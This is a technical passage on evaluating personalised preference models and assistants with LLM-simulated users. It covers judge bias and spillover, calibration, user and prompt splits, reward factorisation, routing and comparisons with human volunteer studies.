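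Researchers who can't remove the drift can still avoid mistaking it for a result. In another experiment, Ren and colleagues asked simulated investors with no colour preference to choose between a volatile fund and a stable one, and assigned brochure colours at random. Switching the user's attitude to risk changed the choice by an average of 95 points when the volatile fund had a vivid brochure and the stable fund a muted one, but by 69.5 points when the colours were reversed. A researcher who used only one arrangement wouldn't have noticed that colour affected the estimate.

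Response pairs for testing formality should therefore make the formal response the longer one in half the pairs and the shorter one in the other half. However, balancing doesn't restore the true effect. In four of the five models in the fund experiment, the effect averaged over both arrangements was still less than 90% of the effect without colours.

### Does the judge reward personalisation or something else?

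A judge that follows a user's traits when choosing between two plain responses may still misjudge a response that merely sounds personal. Spohn and colleagues tested this in the experiment that compared a large and a small Qwen3.5 model. The larger model also answered the prompts when told to write as if it knew the user well, and again when told to be warm, still without any information about a user.

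The judge, gpt-oss-120b, then rated every answer for quality and for personalisation. It rated personalisation once without a user description, once with a random list of attributes and once with a full persona. These are the average scores:

| Response | Quality | Personalised, no description | Personalised, attributes given | Personalised, persona given | Sign-balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
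| 27B, no instruction | 8.06 | 1.90 | 4.87 | 0.81 | 5.52 |
| 27B, pretends to know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 5.48 | 1.78 | 5.42 |
| 27B, warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 5.56 | 1.10 | 5.48 |
| 0.8B, no instruction | 4.98 | 1.55 | 3.41 | 0.68 | 5.40 |

When the judge had no description of the user, pretending to know the user raised the personalisation score from 1.90 to 8.89. The quality score fell, so the judge was rewarding apparent familiarity rather than general quality. Giving the judge a list of the user's attributes reduced the increase to 12.5% but did not reduce the smaller model's disadvantage. A description therefore protects against false familiarity better than against differences in quality.

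The persona-based scores should be read with caution because averages of 0.81 and 0.68 are impossible on the stated scale of 1 to 10. The judge may have given scores of zero, or the analysis may have counted missing answers as zero, but Spohn and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The rise from 0.81 to 1.78 suggests that false familiarity also helped here, though the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

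To calculate the sign-balanced score, the team had the judge rate each answer on the ten response principles. For each rating $s$, they tossed a virtual coin and either kept $s$ or replaced it with $11 - s$, then averaged the results. The expected value is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s + \tfrac{1}{2}(11 - s) = 5.5$$

This holds for any rating, for the same reason that a system that ignores the user earns nothing on average under a hidden mapping. All four kinds of answer scored within about 2% of 5.5, which confirms that the bias cancels. It does not confirm that the judge can detect style, because a judge that returned random numbers would also produce an average score of about 5.5.

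The team's method for choosing a judge does test that ability. It compares a judge's ratings for following and for avoiding each principle, and checks whether the two ratings add up to about 11 (balance) and whether one falls as the other rises (anticorrelation).

A judge can pass one check and fail the other. A judge that always answers 5 for "casual" and 6 for "avoids being casual" is balanced but can't distinguish between responses. Another judge might rate three responses 10, 8 and 6 for "casual" and 6, 8 and 10 for "avoids being casual". The correlation is then −1, but each response's two scores add up to 16, so the judge's scores are too high for both preferences.

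Of the models the team compared, only two Qwen models matched gpt-oss-120b on these properties. Neither check involves human readers, so a judge that applied an odd but consistent definition of "casual" would pass both.

Researchers who give the judge a user description can run a similar test by swapping users. They have the judge rate a response written for a concise, formal user, once for that user and once for a verbose, casual one. If the ratings are 8 and 3, the response specifically suits the first user. If both are 8, the judge is probably rewarding quality or friendliness. Researchers can also include responses that only appear tailored to the user, to check whether the judge rates them highly.

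### How sure is the judge?

Two users can make the same choice with very different degrees of certainty, but a record of A or B doesn't show this. The simplest way to find out is to have the judge rate its certainty. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) did this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, with models of that time. Agreement with people was low and inconsistent overall, but exceeded 80% on two-way choices where the judge reported high certainty. Shenfeld and colleagues took their prompt for the PRISM users from this work, but in their version the judge gives only A or B.

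A judge's stated certainty needs checking too, since the models in the neutrality study often described a preference correctly and then failed to follow it. Researchers can group the judgments by stated certainty and measure how often the choices in each group change when the options are reordered or the call is repeated. If "certain" choices change as often as "uncertain" ones, stated certainty doesn't help identify which choices are reliable.

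When a model reveals its answer probabilities, researchers can measure its certainty directly. The natural logarithm of the odds between two answers corresponds to the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests with a stated direction, the median size of this gap ranged from 6.3 to 33.4, depending on the model. Even at a gap of 6.3, a model chooses the same option 99.8% of the time, compared with 82% for the concise, formal user in the bread example.

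Gaps between response styles may be smaller than those between vivid and muted colours. But if they are as large, a preference model will train on far more consistent choices than people would make. Dividing every gap by the same number before drawing the choices would make the simulated users less decisive without changing which response each one favours. That number has to come from human data.

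Excessive certainty can also hide spillover. Suppose an unwanted association adds 2 to the gap. If the user was indifferent, the chance of choosing the favoured response rises from 50% to 88%. If the gap was already 6, it rises only from 99.75% to 99.97%, and the test for drift will miss it. Ren and colleagues found this in Qwen2.5-32B, whose low average drift came partly from strong default choices. Researchers should test for spillover on pairs where the judge has no strong favourite, or compare the gaps as well as the probabilities.

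Letting the judge answer "no preference" may not solve the problem. When Ren and colleagues added this option, either drift stayed high or, in OLMo-2-32B, the intended effect fell to between 13% and 29% of its original size. Discarding uncertain judgments also has a drawback, because it leaves only the easy pairs, which have obvious differences in style. A researcher who does this should report the share of judgments removed for each user and trait.

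### Acceptance checklist

The numerical limits below for trait effects and spillover follow Ren and colleagues. They are conventions for finding serious faults, and large populations need stricter limits. Researchers should repeat the checks whenever they change the judge model, its prompt or the list of traits.

| Check | Accept if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trait effect | Users choose their assigned pole at least 90% of the time when the responses differ only in that trait | Reword the poles or write more contrasting responses |
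| Presentation order | The two orders nearly always agree on pairs that differ in an active trait | Change the judge, or repeat each order and keep the probabilities |
| Spillover | At most 5% of comparisons on other traits shift by more than 15 points | Give inactive traits a direction, then measure the assigned trait again |
| Strength after repair | The assigned trait keeps at least 90% of its original effect | Shorten the description or use fewer traits |
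| Swapped users | A personalised response scores higher for its own user than for the opposite user, and pretended familiarity earns no bonus | Have the judge rate each trait separately |
| Opposite ratings | Ratings for following and avoiding each trait add up to about 11 and are strongly negatively correlated | Drop the trait or change the judge |
| Certainty | Stated certainty predicts which choices survive repetition, and choices are not almost all above 99% | Ignore the stated certainty, or reduce the score gaps |

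## Testing preference models and personalised responses

Once the simulated users reliably hold their assigned preferences, researchers can use them to test preference models, which predict which response a user will choose, and personalised assistants, which write responses the user should like. An assistant can fail because it infers the wrong preferences, or because it infers the right ones but writes badly in that style. Either kind of system can also score well because the designer built users that happen to suit it.

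### Splitting users and prompts

A preference model may struggle with people it has never encountered, with text it has never encountered, or with both. To separate these problems, Shenfeld and colleagues split their table of judgments in both directions, with about 80% of the users and 80% of the response pairs on the training side. For 84 users and 100 pairs, this gives roughly the following four parts:

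| | 80 training pairs | 20 new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 67 training users | Training set: 5,360 judgments | Validation set: 1,340 judgments |
| 17 held-out users | Calibration set: 1,360 judgments | Test set: 340 judgments |

The validation set tests whether the model can predict how a user in the training data will choose between new responses, which Barreto and colleagues call intra-user generalisation. Inter-user generalisation is the ability to predict the choices of people outside the training data, which a product needs whenever somebody new signs up.

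A model adapts to each held-out user using five or ten of that user's choices from the calibration set. It then predicts the same user's choices on new prompts in the test set.

Comparing the validation and test results helps show why a model fails. A model that does well on the validation set but badly on the test set has trouble adapting to new users. If it does badly on both, it probably hasn't learned to recognise the relevant traits in unfamiliar text.

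Splitting the 8,400 judgments at random would hide these problems. Nearly every user and every response pair would appear in both the training and test sets, so a model could score well by memorising which users tend to agree on which pairs.

The test set is also small, with 340 judgments from only 17 users and 20 pairs. If the judgments were independent, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 2 points, but the true error is larger because many judgments share a user or a pair. Researchers should therefore retrain the model on new splits with different users and pairs, as well as on the same split.

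### Measures and baselines

The usual measure for a preference model is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first response a higher chance of being chosen in a random pair where the user chose the first response than in a random pair where the user chose the second. A model that guesses at random scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%.

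Suppose a model predicts the probability that a user will choose the first response in a pair. It predicts 0.9 and 0.6 for two pairs where the user chose the first response, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two pairs where the user chose the second. There are four ways to match a pair from the first group with one from the second. In three of them, the model gives the higher probability to the pair from the first group, so the AUC is 75%.

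AUC depends only on the order of the predictions. Multiplying every score gap by ten would make the predictions far too confident without changing the AUC, so researchers who need realistic probabilities should also check whether predictions of 80% come true about 80% of the time. AUC also requires a definite choice for each pair, so researchers must drop or round the 0.5 values that arise when a judge's answers contradict each other.

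A personalised assistant is usually measured by its win rate against the non-personalised baseline, often with a tie counted as half a win. Spohn and colleagues instead report the ratio of wins to losses, leaving out ties. A ratio of 1 means no advantage, and a ratio of 3 means the system won 75% of the comparisons that had a winner.

Neither measure is very informative without baselines for comparison. The first baseline is a single model trained on all users' choices, with no information about who made each one. If a personalised model outperforms it, information about the user helped. But this baseline is easy to beat in an evenly crossed population, because opposite preferences cancel out.

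Training a separate model for each user provides the opposite comparison. Each model can in principle fit its own user, but it learns nothing from the others. If a personalised method does no better than these separate models with ten answers per user, it hasn't found anything that users have in common.

An oracle is a system that is told the user's true preference, which is possible only because the researcher assigned it. Comparing a preference model's score with the oracle's shows how much of the model's error better inference could remove. The oracle is the formula if a formula defines the user, but if a language model plays the user, the researcher can run that judge again with the same description. A preference model can't be expected to predict the judge's choices more reliably than the judge repeats them.

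### Predicting choices with reward factorisation

Shenfeld and colleagues assume that everyone judges responses by the same few qualities but gives them different weights. The score that user i gives to response y is

$$r_i(x,y) = \lambda_i \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

Each $\phi^j$ is a base function that scores the response on one quality, and $\lambda_i^j$ is the weight that user i gives to that quality. All users share the base functions, so a new user adds only J unknown weights. The team used eight base functions for the 84 users.

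In the bread example, suppose the two base functions measure conciseness and formality, and the short answer scores 1.0 higher than the long one on conciseness and 0.5 higher on formality. A user who prefers concise, formal answers, with weights of (1, 1), has a score gap of 1.5 and chooses the short answer 82% of the time. A user who prefers verbose, formal answers, with weights of (−1, 1), has a gap of −0.5 and chooses the short answer 38% of the time.

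A neural network, here the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, learns the base functions while the training procedure also finds the users' weights. Learning both at once is difficult because only their product affects the predictions. For example, multiplying every base function by ten and dividing every weight by ten gives the same fit. The training procedure also improves its solution in small steps, so it can get stuck on one of many poor combinations.

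The team therefore start from a rough solution. Singular value decomposition rewrites the table of judgments A as the product

$$A = U\Sigma V^\top$$

and keeping only the J largest entries of Σ gives the best approximation to the table with J dimensions. Multiplying U by the square root of Σ provides initial weights for the users, and multiplying the square root of Σ by $V^\top$ provides initial values for the response pairs. The network first learns to reproduce these values from the text. The team then adjust the network and the weights together to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. When they left out either the initial solution or the penalty, results varied much more from one training run to the next.

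For a new user, the base functions stay fixed and the model only has to find the weights. It maximises

$$\sum_s \log P(\text{choice } s \mid \lambda) - \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert\lambda\rVert^2$$

This is logistic regression with a penalty, which has a single best solution. When there are only a few answers, the penalty (of strength β) keeps the weights close to zero.

The method can also choose which questions to ask. Let d be the difference between two responses on all the base functions. The uncertainty about the user's choice is proportional to

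$$\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}, \qquad H = \sum_s \sigma'(\lambda \cdot d_s)\, d_s d_s^\top + \beta I$$

The matrix H represents the information gained from earlier questions. The slope of the sigmoid, σ′, is largest when the model assigns both options equal probability, so a question with a predictable answer adds little to H.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the user has answered four questions about responses that differed by 1 in conciseness and were equally formal, each with a slope of 0.2. H is then 0.9 for conciseness and 0.1 for formality. Another question about conciseness has an uncertainty of 1/√0.9, or 1.05, while one about formality has an uncertainty of 1/√0.1, or 3.16, so the method selects the question about formality. In the experiments, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

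Shenfeld and colleagues compared reward factorisation with two other methods on the 84 users. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a neural network to compress a user's answers into a hidden vector, on which the reward model then bases its scores. Pluralistic alignment (PAL) places users and responses in the same space and scores a response by its distance from the user. These are the results from March 2025, with 95% confidence intervals:

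| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward factorisation | 77 ± 1.8% | 83 ± 1.6% | 85 ± 1.6% |
| VPL | 78 ± 1.8% | 80 ± 1.7% | 80 ± 1.7% |
| PAL | 56 ± 2.2% | 59 ± 2.1% | 61 ± 2.1% |

After five answers, reward factorisation and VPL perform too similarly to tell which is better. VPL stops improving at ten answers, while reward factorisation keeps improving.

The text describes the percentages as AUC on unseen responses, but the table's caption calls them win rates over the original model's responses. AUC seems more likely because the text is more specific about the procedure. Anyone quoting the figures should check the later version, published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025.

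The other baselines make the benefit of sharing clearer. With fewer than ten answers, reward factorisation had a 10–15% higher AUC than a single model for all users. A model trained only on one user's choices needed more than 500 to reach full performance, about 25 times as many as reward factorisation.

The team also tested responses on their PRISM-based population, in which GPT-4o simulates real participants based on their profiles. Responses that followed the participants' own written instructions for a chatbot won 61.9% of comparisons with non-personalised ones. Responses steered by reward factorisation won 76.7% after five simulated choices and 80.2% after ten. Reward factorisation had the higher win rate even though the profiles given to the judge included the written instructions, which favoured the responses that followed them.

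### Writing for users who never state a preference

The test users in APM only write prompts and don't answer questions as new users do in reward factorisation. An assistant therefore has to infer from their writing how they like to be answered. In May 2026, Spohn and colleagues tested several methods on their default population of 4,000 training users and 1,000 test users, each with one active attribute and two earlier prompts. They averaged the results over ten random mappings.

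The most successful method was routing. For each training user and each response principle, a model writes one response that follows the principle and one that avoids it, and the simulated user scores both. The principle with the largest score difference becomes the user's label. For example, a user who gives 9 to an elaborate response and 2 to a terse one, but 5 to a casual response and 4 to a formal one, gets the label "elaborate". A classifier learns to predict these labels from the users' prompts. For a test user, the predicted label becomes an instruction to the assistant.

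The team also tested two retrieval methods, which both find the three training users most similar to the test user. One shows the assistant those users' best- and worst-scoring responses, and the other shows it written summaries of what they liked. A fourth method, prompt optimisation, converts the user's prompts into a vector that the assistant reads as if it were a word.

The table gives the ratio of wins to losses against the non-personalised baseline:

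| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-27B | Qwen-3.5-27B, two active attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-personalised | 1.01 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Retrieval of responses | 0.99 | 1.17 | 1.08 |
| Retrieval of summaries | 0.98 | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Prompt optimisation | 1.00 | – | – |
| Routing | 1.40 | 1.79 | 1.68 |
| Oracle | 1.64 | 2.88 | 2.68 |

The first row is a useful check. It presumably compares two sets of non-personalised responses, and its ratios are close to 1, as the theory predicts.

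With Qwen, routing won about 64% of the comparisons that had a winner, and retrieval about 54%. The oracle, which instructs the assistant using the user's true strongest preference, won only 74%. Some prompts, such as short factual questions, leave little room for style, and the ordinary response sometimes suits the user by chance. The oracle's score is therefore a fairer benchmark for routing than 100%.

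The oracle also shows where each assistant needs to improve. Routing raised Qwen's average score by 1.11, while the oracle raised it by 1.93, so much of the available gain depended on better inference. The oracle raised Llama's score by only 1.00. Even perfect inference would leave Llama well behind Qwen, because Llama changes its style less effectively when told to.

Longer histories helped routing on Qwen, raising its ratio from 1.52 with one earlier prompt to 2.21 with four. The ratio for retrieving summaries rose from 1.03 to 1.23, while the ratio for retrieving responses barely changed. Training the classifier to predict a user's scores for all 20 candidate responses, instead of a single label, also helped a little, raising the ratio from 1.79 to 1.90.

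Adding traits makes the task harder, as these ratios for Qwen show:

| Attributes and principles | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of responses | 1.46 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.17 |
| Routing | 4.61 | 3.78 | 2.58 | 2.18 | 1.79 |
| Oracle | 5.22 | 3.23 | 2.85 | 2.89 | 2.88 |

The classifier chooses between four labels with two principles and twenty with ten. But the oracle doesn't have to infer anything, and its ratio also drops as the number of principles rises from two to six. Part of the decline for routing must therefore come from the principles themselves, some of which are harder to express than others.

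With four principles, routing did better than the oracle, so the oracle isn't a strict upper limit. The difference may be due to chance, or routing may sometimes give an instruction that is technically wrong but changes the quality being judged more than the correct one does. For example, telling an assistant to be casual might make its reply less emotionally neutral than telling it to avoid neutrality would.

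Personalisation also had a cost that these ratios don't capture, because the judge rates only style. Spohn and colleagues ran the assistants on MMLU-Pro (difficult multiple-choice questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the part of BBQ that tests for stereotypes about age. These are Qwen's accuracies:

| Benchmark | Non-personalised | Routing | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
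| MMLU-Pro | 57.5% | 53.0% | 55.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 70.5% | 74.8% |
| BBQ (age) | 92.9% | 78.8% | 84.7% |

The team describe such losses as generally small, but a fall of 14 points on BBQ is substantial. The oracle's answers also became less accurate, even though its instructions about style were correct, so inference errors can't be the only cause. Tests of personalised responses should therefore also check their content.

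### A population without a language-model judge

Barreto and colleagues developed the reward-feature model at the same time as reward factorisation, and the two are nearly the same kind of preference model. They tested theirs on users simulated by a program. Each user likes or dislikes each of 13 measurable features and always chooses the response with the higher total across them. The text came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and AI responses, with 60,829 pairs for training and 985 for testing.

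The model didn't have access to the 13 features and had to learn its own. After training on 60 users, it predicted the choices of 500 held-out users with these accuracies:

| Answers from each new user | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54.8% | 57.5% | 58.9% | 70.5% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 79.0% |

A single model for all users was right 62.6% of the time, so the personalised model was less accurate than the single model when it had five answers or fewer. A product built this way should use the single model until it has enough answers from a user, or start each new user with the average user's weights and adjust them gradually.

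These accuracies can't be compared directly with the AUC figures for the 84 users, because each user here cares about 13 features rather than having two active traits, and the questions were random. The program's choices are perfectly consistent, so an oracle would score 100%. The 21% of choices that the model still gets wrong after 90 answers are therefore due to the model, not to noise in the choices.

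Another baseline shows how much the reward-feature model gained from training data that identified who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues took the model trained for everyone and fitted only its last layer to each new user, using ten answers. This baseline's accuracy was 62.9%, practically the same as without adaptation, while the reward-feature model's was 70.5%. Pooling the training users had apparently removed the information needed to tell new users apart.

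The team also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's choices and asked them to predict another, which both did at about chance level. When the simulated user instead preferred whichever response GPT-4 had rated more helpful, the models predicted correctly 62–64% of the time, but Gemini did just as well without any examples. The predictions seem to reflect the models' own ranking of responses, which matched GPT-4's ratings better than it matched a preference for adverbs.

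The prompt probably contributed to this failure. It told the models to act as an impartial judge, evaluate quality and be as objective as possible, and presented the user's choices only as examples of the task. Asking the models to predict this user's choice would be a fairer test, and newer models may also do better.

To test responses without a language-model judge, Barreto and colleagues generated 40 candidates per prompt with two Gemma 2 models. The personalised and general models each selected one, and the user's true formula determined which was better. The personalised model's selection won more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. This comparison is easier to trust than one that relies on a judge, although a formula based on word counts captures only a narrow part of style.

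### When the population suits the method

The 13-feature population removes the language-model judge, but its users still add up their preferences one feature at a time. The APM formula is also additive. Spohn and colleagues replaced its default mapping with one that linked every attribute to every principle, and the results hardly changed, but each user's score was still a weighted sum.

Such a population favours a model that assumes a weighted sum. The 84 users are built from seven traits, and reward factorisation had eight base functions to describe them. The result shows that the method can recover this kind of structure, but it is weaker evidence that the method would beat VPL on people whose tastes fit that structure less well. Barreto and colleagues found almost no difference on four simulated users from earlier work on VPL, each of whom cared about a single quality such as honesty.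 Their model predicted 61.6% of choices correctly, and VPL had scored 61.5% in a slightly different test. The comparison used familiar users, so it doesn't cover adaptation to new ones.

Researchers can make the test harder by adding interactions between traits. Suppose a user likes jokes in casual replies but dislikes them in formal ones. Each reply gets a humour score of +1 if it is humorous and −1 if it is serious, and a casualness score of +1 if it is casual and −1 if it is formal. The product of the two scores is +1 for the humorous, casual reply and the serious, formal one, and −1 for the other two. No weighted sum of humour and casualness can rank both replies in the first pair above both in the second, because the weighted sums in each pair always add up to zero.

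A population with adjustable interactions could use the formula

$$r_i(y) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(y) + \gamma \sum_{j<k} v_{ijk}\, s_j(y)\, s_k(y)$$

Here $s_j(y)$ is the response's score on trait j, the w and v terms are the user's weights, and γ sets the strength of the interactions. At γ = 0 the population is additive. Raising γ in steps would show how strong the interactions must be before a method loses its advantage.

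Reward factorisation might pass this test. Its base functions are neural networks, so one could learn to recognise jokes that suit the tone of a reply. But it needs more base functions as users differ in more ways. Seven traits have 21 possible two-way interactions, so users who vary independently on all the traits and interactions could require 28 base functions instead of seven.

A test on held-out users can also be too easy, because their traits usually appear in the training data. Researchers can avoid this by holding out every user with a preference about one trait, such as formality. They can then repeat the test for each of the other six traits.

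A factorised model will probably do badly here, since no training user was given a preference about formality and the model had no need for a base function to represent one. Comparing it with a single model for all users is more informative. A well-designed system should fall back to the general prediction when the traits it has learned don't fit a user's choices, while a poorly designed one will match them to the wrong trait and do worse. The researcher should also check for spillover between traits in the judge's choices. If training users who prefer serious replies also tend to choose formal ones, the model will already have learned something about formality.

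Barreto and colleagues came closer to testing unfamiliar preferences by using existing reward models as users. In each round, they trained on all but one of them and then adapted to the remaining one with 50 of its choices. They used eight public reward models for UltraFeedback and, for a second dataset, used the same ten as Zollo and colleagues. The reward-feature model matched or beat both the general model and the version with an adapted last layer in most rounds. These users were not built from a short list of traits, so the result is more convincing than another success on an additive population. However, they kept only response pairs on which at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so the experiment overstates how much disagreement a system would normally face.

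Using one language model in several roles creates a different problem. GPT-4o both wrote the response pairs for the 84 users and made the users' choices, so a preference model will probably find those choices easier to predict than people's. In APM, gpt-oss-120b wrote the users' prompts and judged the responses, but other models wrote those responses. The random mapping stops the judge's biases from rewarding a system that ignores the user, but they can still affect how much a personalised system gains, because the judge decides what counts as casual or elaborate.

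*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang et al., 2026) uses separate models to play the user, answer the user, and add noise such as spelling errors. This separation makes it easier to tell where variation in a conversation comes from. The user's opening request reflects their personality only about half the time. The same change would be useful in APM, where every prompt carries the assigned style and anxious users say that they are nervous.

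Separate models may still interpret styles in the same way, so researchers should also change the judge and check whether the results hold. They can have two models from different developers each write a set of responses, then have both models judge both sets. Suppose a method beats its baseline by 20 points when the same model writes and judges, but by only 8 points when different models do. The 12-point difference probably arises because the same model applies its own interpretation of a style to both tasks. If changing the judge reverses the ranking of two methods, researchers can't tell from the simulated users which is better.

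## Comparing simulated users with people

To find out whether results from simulated users hold for people, researchers have to give both groups the same task and compare what they do. The two groups can agree in four ways:

- in their average choice, if both choose each option equally often overall
- in individual choices, if each simulated user chooses what its human counterpart chooses
- in the spread between users, if simulated users differ from one another as much as people do
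- in the ranking of methods, if the same method comes out best with both groups

Agreement of one kind doesn't guarantee another. Suppose 60 of 100 people always choose concise answers and the other 40 always choose verbose ones. A researcher who builds one simulated user per person could end up with any of the three populations below the first row:

| Population | Average share choosing concise | Choices that match the person's | Spread between users | Does personalisation help? |
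|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 people, for reference | 60% | 100% | Two camps | Yes |
| Everyone always chooses concise | 100% | 60% | None | No |
| Everyone chooses concise 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | None | No |
| 60 always choose concise and 40 verbose, paired with people at random | 60% | 52% | Two camps | Yes |

The 52% is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4. Of the three simulated populations, the one that predicts individuals best is useless for testing personalisation, because one style suits all its users. The last population predicts individuals barely better than chance, but its users have stable, opposite tastes, so a test on them would correctly show that a personalised system beats a non-personalised one.

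### Simulated preferences tried on 28 volunteers

The most encouraging evidence about style comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who in March 2025 took a preference model trained only on their 84 simulated users and adapted it to people. Because the model used reward factorisation, they adapted it by finding each volunteer's weights on score functions learned from the simulated users.

Each volunteer saw 30 prompts, each with two answers, and chose one answer or neither. The method selected the first 15 comparisons to learn as much as possible about the volunteer's weights. The other 15 were random and tested the learned weights, and the volunteers didn't know about the split. In the test comparisons, one answer was an ordinary GPT-4o response and the other was a revision of it. The team couldn't fine-tune GPT-4o, so they had it write a large pool of revisions with random traits and used the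 preference model to pick the one that best suited the volunteer.

The personalised answers won 67% of the comparisons (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). This suggests that, with only 15 choices from each person, score functions learned from simulated users can pick out answers that real people like. The figure doesn't measure agreement between the volunteers and the simulated users, because they didn't judge the same pairs.

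The interval extends 9.6 points either side of 67%, but it would have extended only about 4.5 if all 420 test comparisons had been independent. The extra width makes sense if the team calculated the interval across volunteers, whose individual win rates would then have had a standard deviation of about 25 points. With 15 comparisons each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, so most of the variation probably reflects real differences in how much people gained. This fits the mix of enthusiastic and near-indifferent volunteers that the team reported.

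The volunteers were all from Harvard or MIT and had backgrounds in science or engineering. People outside that group may care about other traits, or find the same revisions stiff or odd. The histogram of individual win rates covers only 25 of the 28 participants, and the team don't explain why three are missing.

The bigger problem is that the study always compared a revised, personalised answer with a first-draft baseline. The team did this so that the two answers would differ in little besides style, but a second pass can improve an answer for everybody. They report no control condition in which volunteers saw answers revised to suit another person's traits. If such answers had beaten the baseline 60% of the time, only 7 of the personalised answers' 17 points above an even split would have come from fitting the individual. A future study could easily add this control by swapping the learned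 weights between pairs of volunteers.

### Average and individual choices

*PRISM-X* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, from experiments on personalised fine-tuning. Its team matched simulated and human rankings of the same models in 1,855 trials from 497 people. They summarised each set of rankings with a Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula from pairs to longer lists. Each AI model gets a positive number $w$, its worth, and the probability of the order A, B, C is

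$$P(A, B, C) = \frac{w_A}{w_A + w_B + w_C} \times \frac{w_B}{w_B + w_C}$$

With worths of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%.

The worths from simulated rankings correlated at 0.99 with those from human rankings. A correlation can be high just because one model is clearly best or worst, so the size of the errors is more informative. The root mean square error was small, at 0.010. In a second condition, in which the simulated users took part in the conversations, the correlation was 0.98 and the error 0.012. This is strong evidence that simulated users can reproduce people's average choices and the resulting order of the models.

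Both figures pool everybody's rankings, though, so the coin-tossing population in the table would also do well on such a test. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge the same problem in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*. They trained a simulator on prediction-market prices, which combine many people's beliefs, and tested it separately on individuals because a good fit to the group doesn't guarantee a good fit to each person.

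To measure individual agreement, the *PRISM-X* team calculated Kendall's τ for each trial:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Four models form six pairs. If a simulated user orders one pair differently from the human ranking, Kendall's τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings score 1, and random rankings average 0.

The team compared these scores with human self-consistency, which is a fairer standard than perfect agreement. In the bread example, the concise, formal user picks the short answer 82% of the time, so if asked twice, they would make the same choice only about 70% of the time. A simulated user drawing its choices from the same formula, using the exact score gap, would match the user just as often. It could reach 82% by always picking the short answer, but that would overstate how consistently the user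 prefers it.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) tests whether a language model can imitate a particular evaluator. Without examples of the evaluator's judgments, the model scored 0.452 on a harmlessness dataset and 0.496 on a helpfulness dataset. Both scores were higher than the 0.333 for random selection, but the model was still wrong about half the time.

The team then showed the model some of the evaluator's earlier judgments. They also tried examples from other evaluators, a control similar to the one missing from the volunteer study, to check that any gain came from information about that evaluator. For most evaluators, their own examples worked better, and the advantage was largest with four to eight examples. It is therefore worth collecting a few of a person's past choices when a simulated user has to represent that person. The experiment covers judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which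 people may express more consistently than preferences about style.

### The same style task with GPT-4o users and with people

If simulated users rank methods correctly, a method that beats the baseline with them should also beat it with people. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested this by running nearly the same experiment with people and with simulated users.

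In each round, GPT-4o summarised a Wikipedia article, and a user edited the summary to suit an assigned audience, such as young children watching television. The researchers compared three ways of writing the next summary. The baseline ignored the user's edits. In-context learning added up to five earlier summaries and their edited versions to the prompt. Rolling preferences kept a written list of what the user seemed to want and updated it after each edit.

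The main measure of success was BERTScore, which compares the meaning of two texts. A high score means the user changed little. The simulated users were also GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and completed 12 runs per method.

| | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries per user | 20 | 10 |
| Audiences | 4 | 2 |
| In-context learning | Beat the baseline after one edit, then levelled off | No significant improvement |
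| Rolling preferences | Beat the baseline after one edit, then levelled off | Improved from first to last summary |
| Average length of edited children's summaries | 157.3 tokens | 87.6 tokens |
| Lexical diversity of those summaries | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Reading ease of those summaries (higher is easier) | 76.8 | 63.6 |

A developer would conclude from the simulation that both methods work and learn almost everything from a single edit. Gröner and Chiou concluded from the human experiment that neither method was worth the extra computation. They doubt even the one positive result, because everyone in the rolling-preferences group seemed to have just cut sentences, with little rewording.

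The edited texts suggest why the simulation was too easy. GPT-4o always wrote long, lively, simple stories for children, while people made smaller and less predictable changes. In one case the system correctly noted that a participant had shortened the summary a lot but didn't record the length the person wanted, so later summaries stayed long. The same model also wrote the summaries and played the users, so it could probably copy its own idea of a children's style easily.

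GPT-4o also edited too often. When the researchers told it to revise every summary, it rewrote ones that already suited the audience. They reduced the problem by first asking it whether the summary was appropriate and letting it leave the text unchanged if it answered yes. Design choices like this can make a simulated user more realistic without a better model.

The human results are too weak to show which methods work for people. Of the 76 people recruited, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou removed 18 who took less than five minutes and another 16 who left the first summary unchanged, leaving 30 people in three groups of 8 to 13. With 13 people in a group, their test would usually miss an improvement smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations, so in-context learning may have helped without the study detecting it.

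The exclusions may also have distorted the comparison. Someone who left the first summary unchanged may have been careless or may have liked it. The rolling-preferences group lost the most people, possibly because that method took longer to load, and those who stayed may have been the ones happy to do little. Gröner and Chiou repeated the analysis with the 16 non-editors included, and again only rolling preferences improved. They report a p-value of 0.002 for this improvement, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.02, which is weaker evidence.

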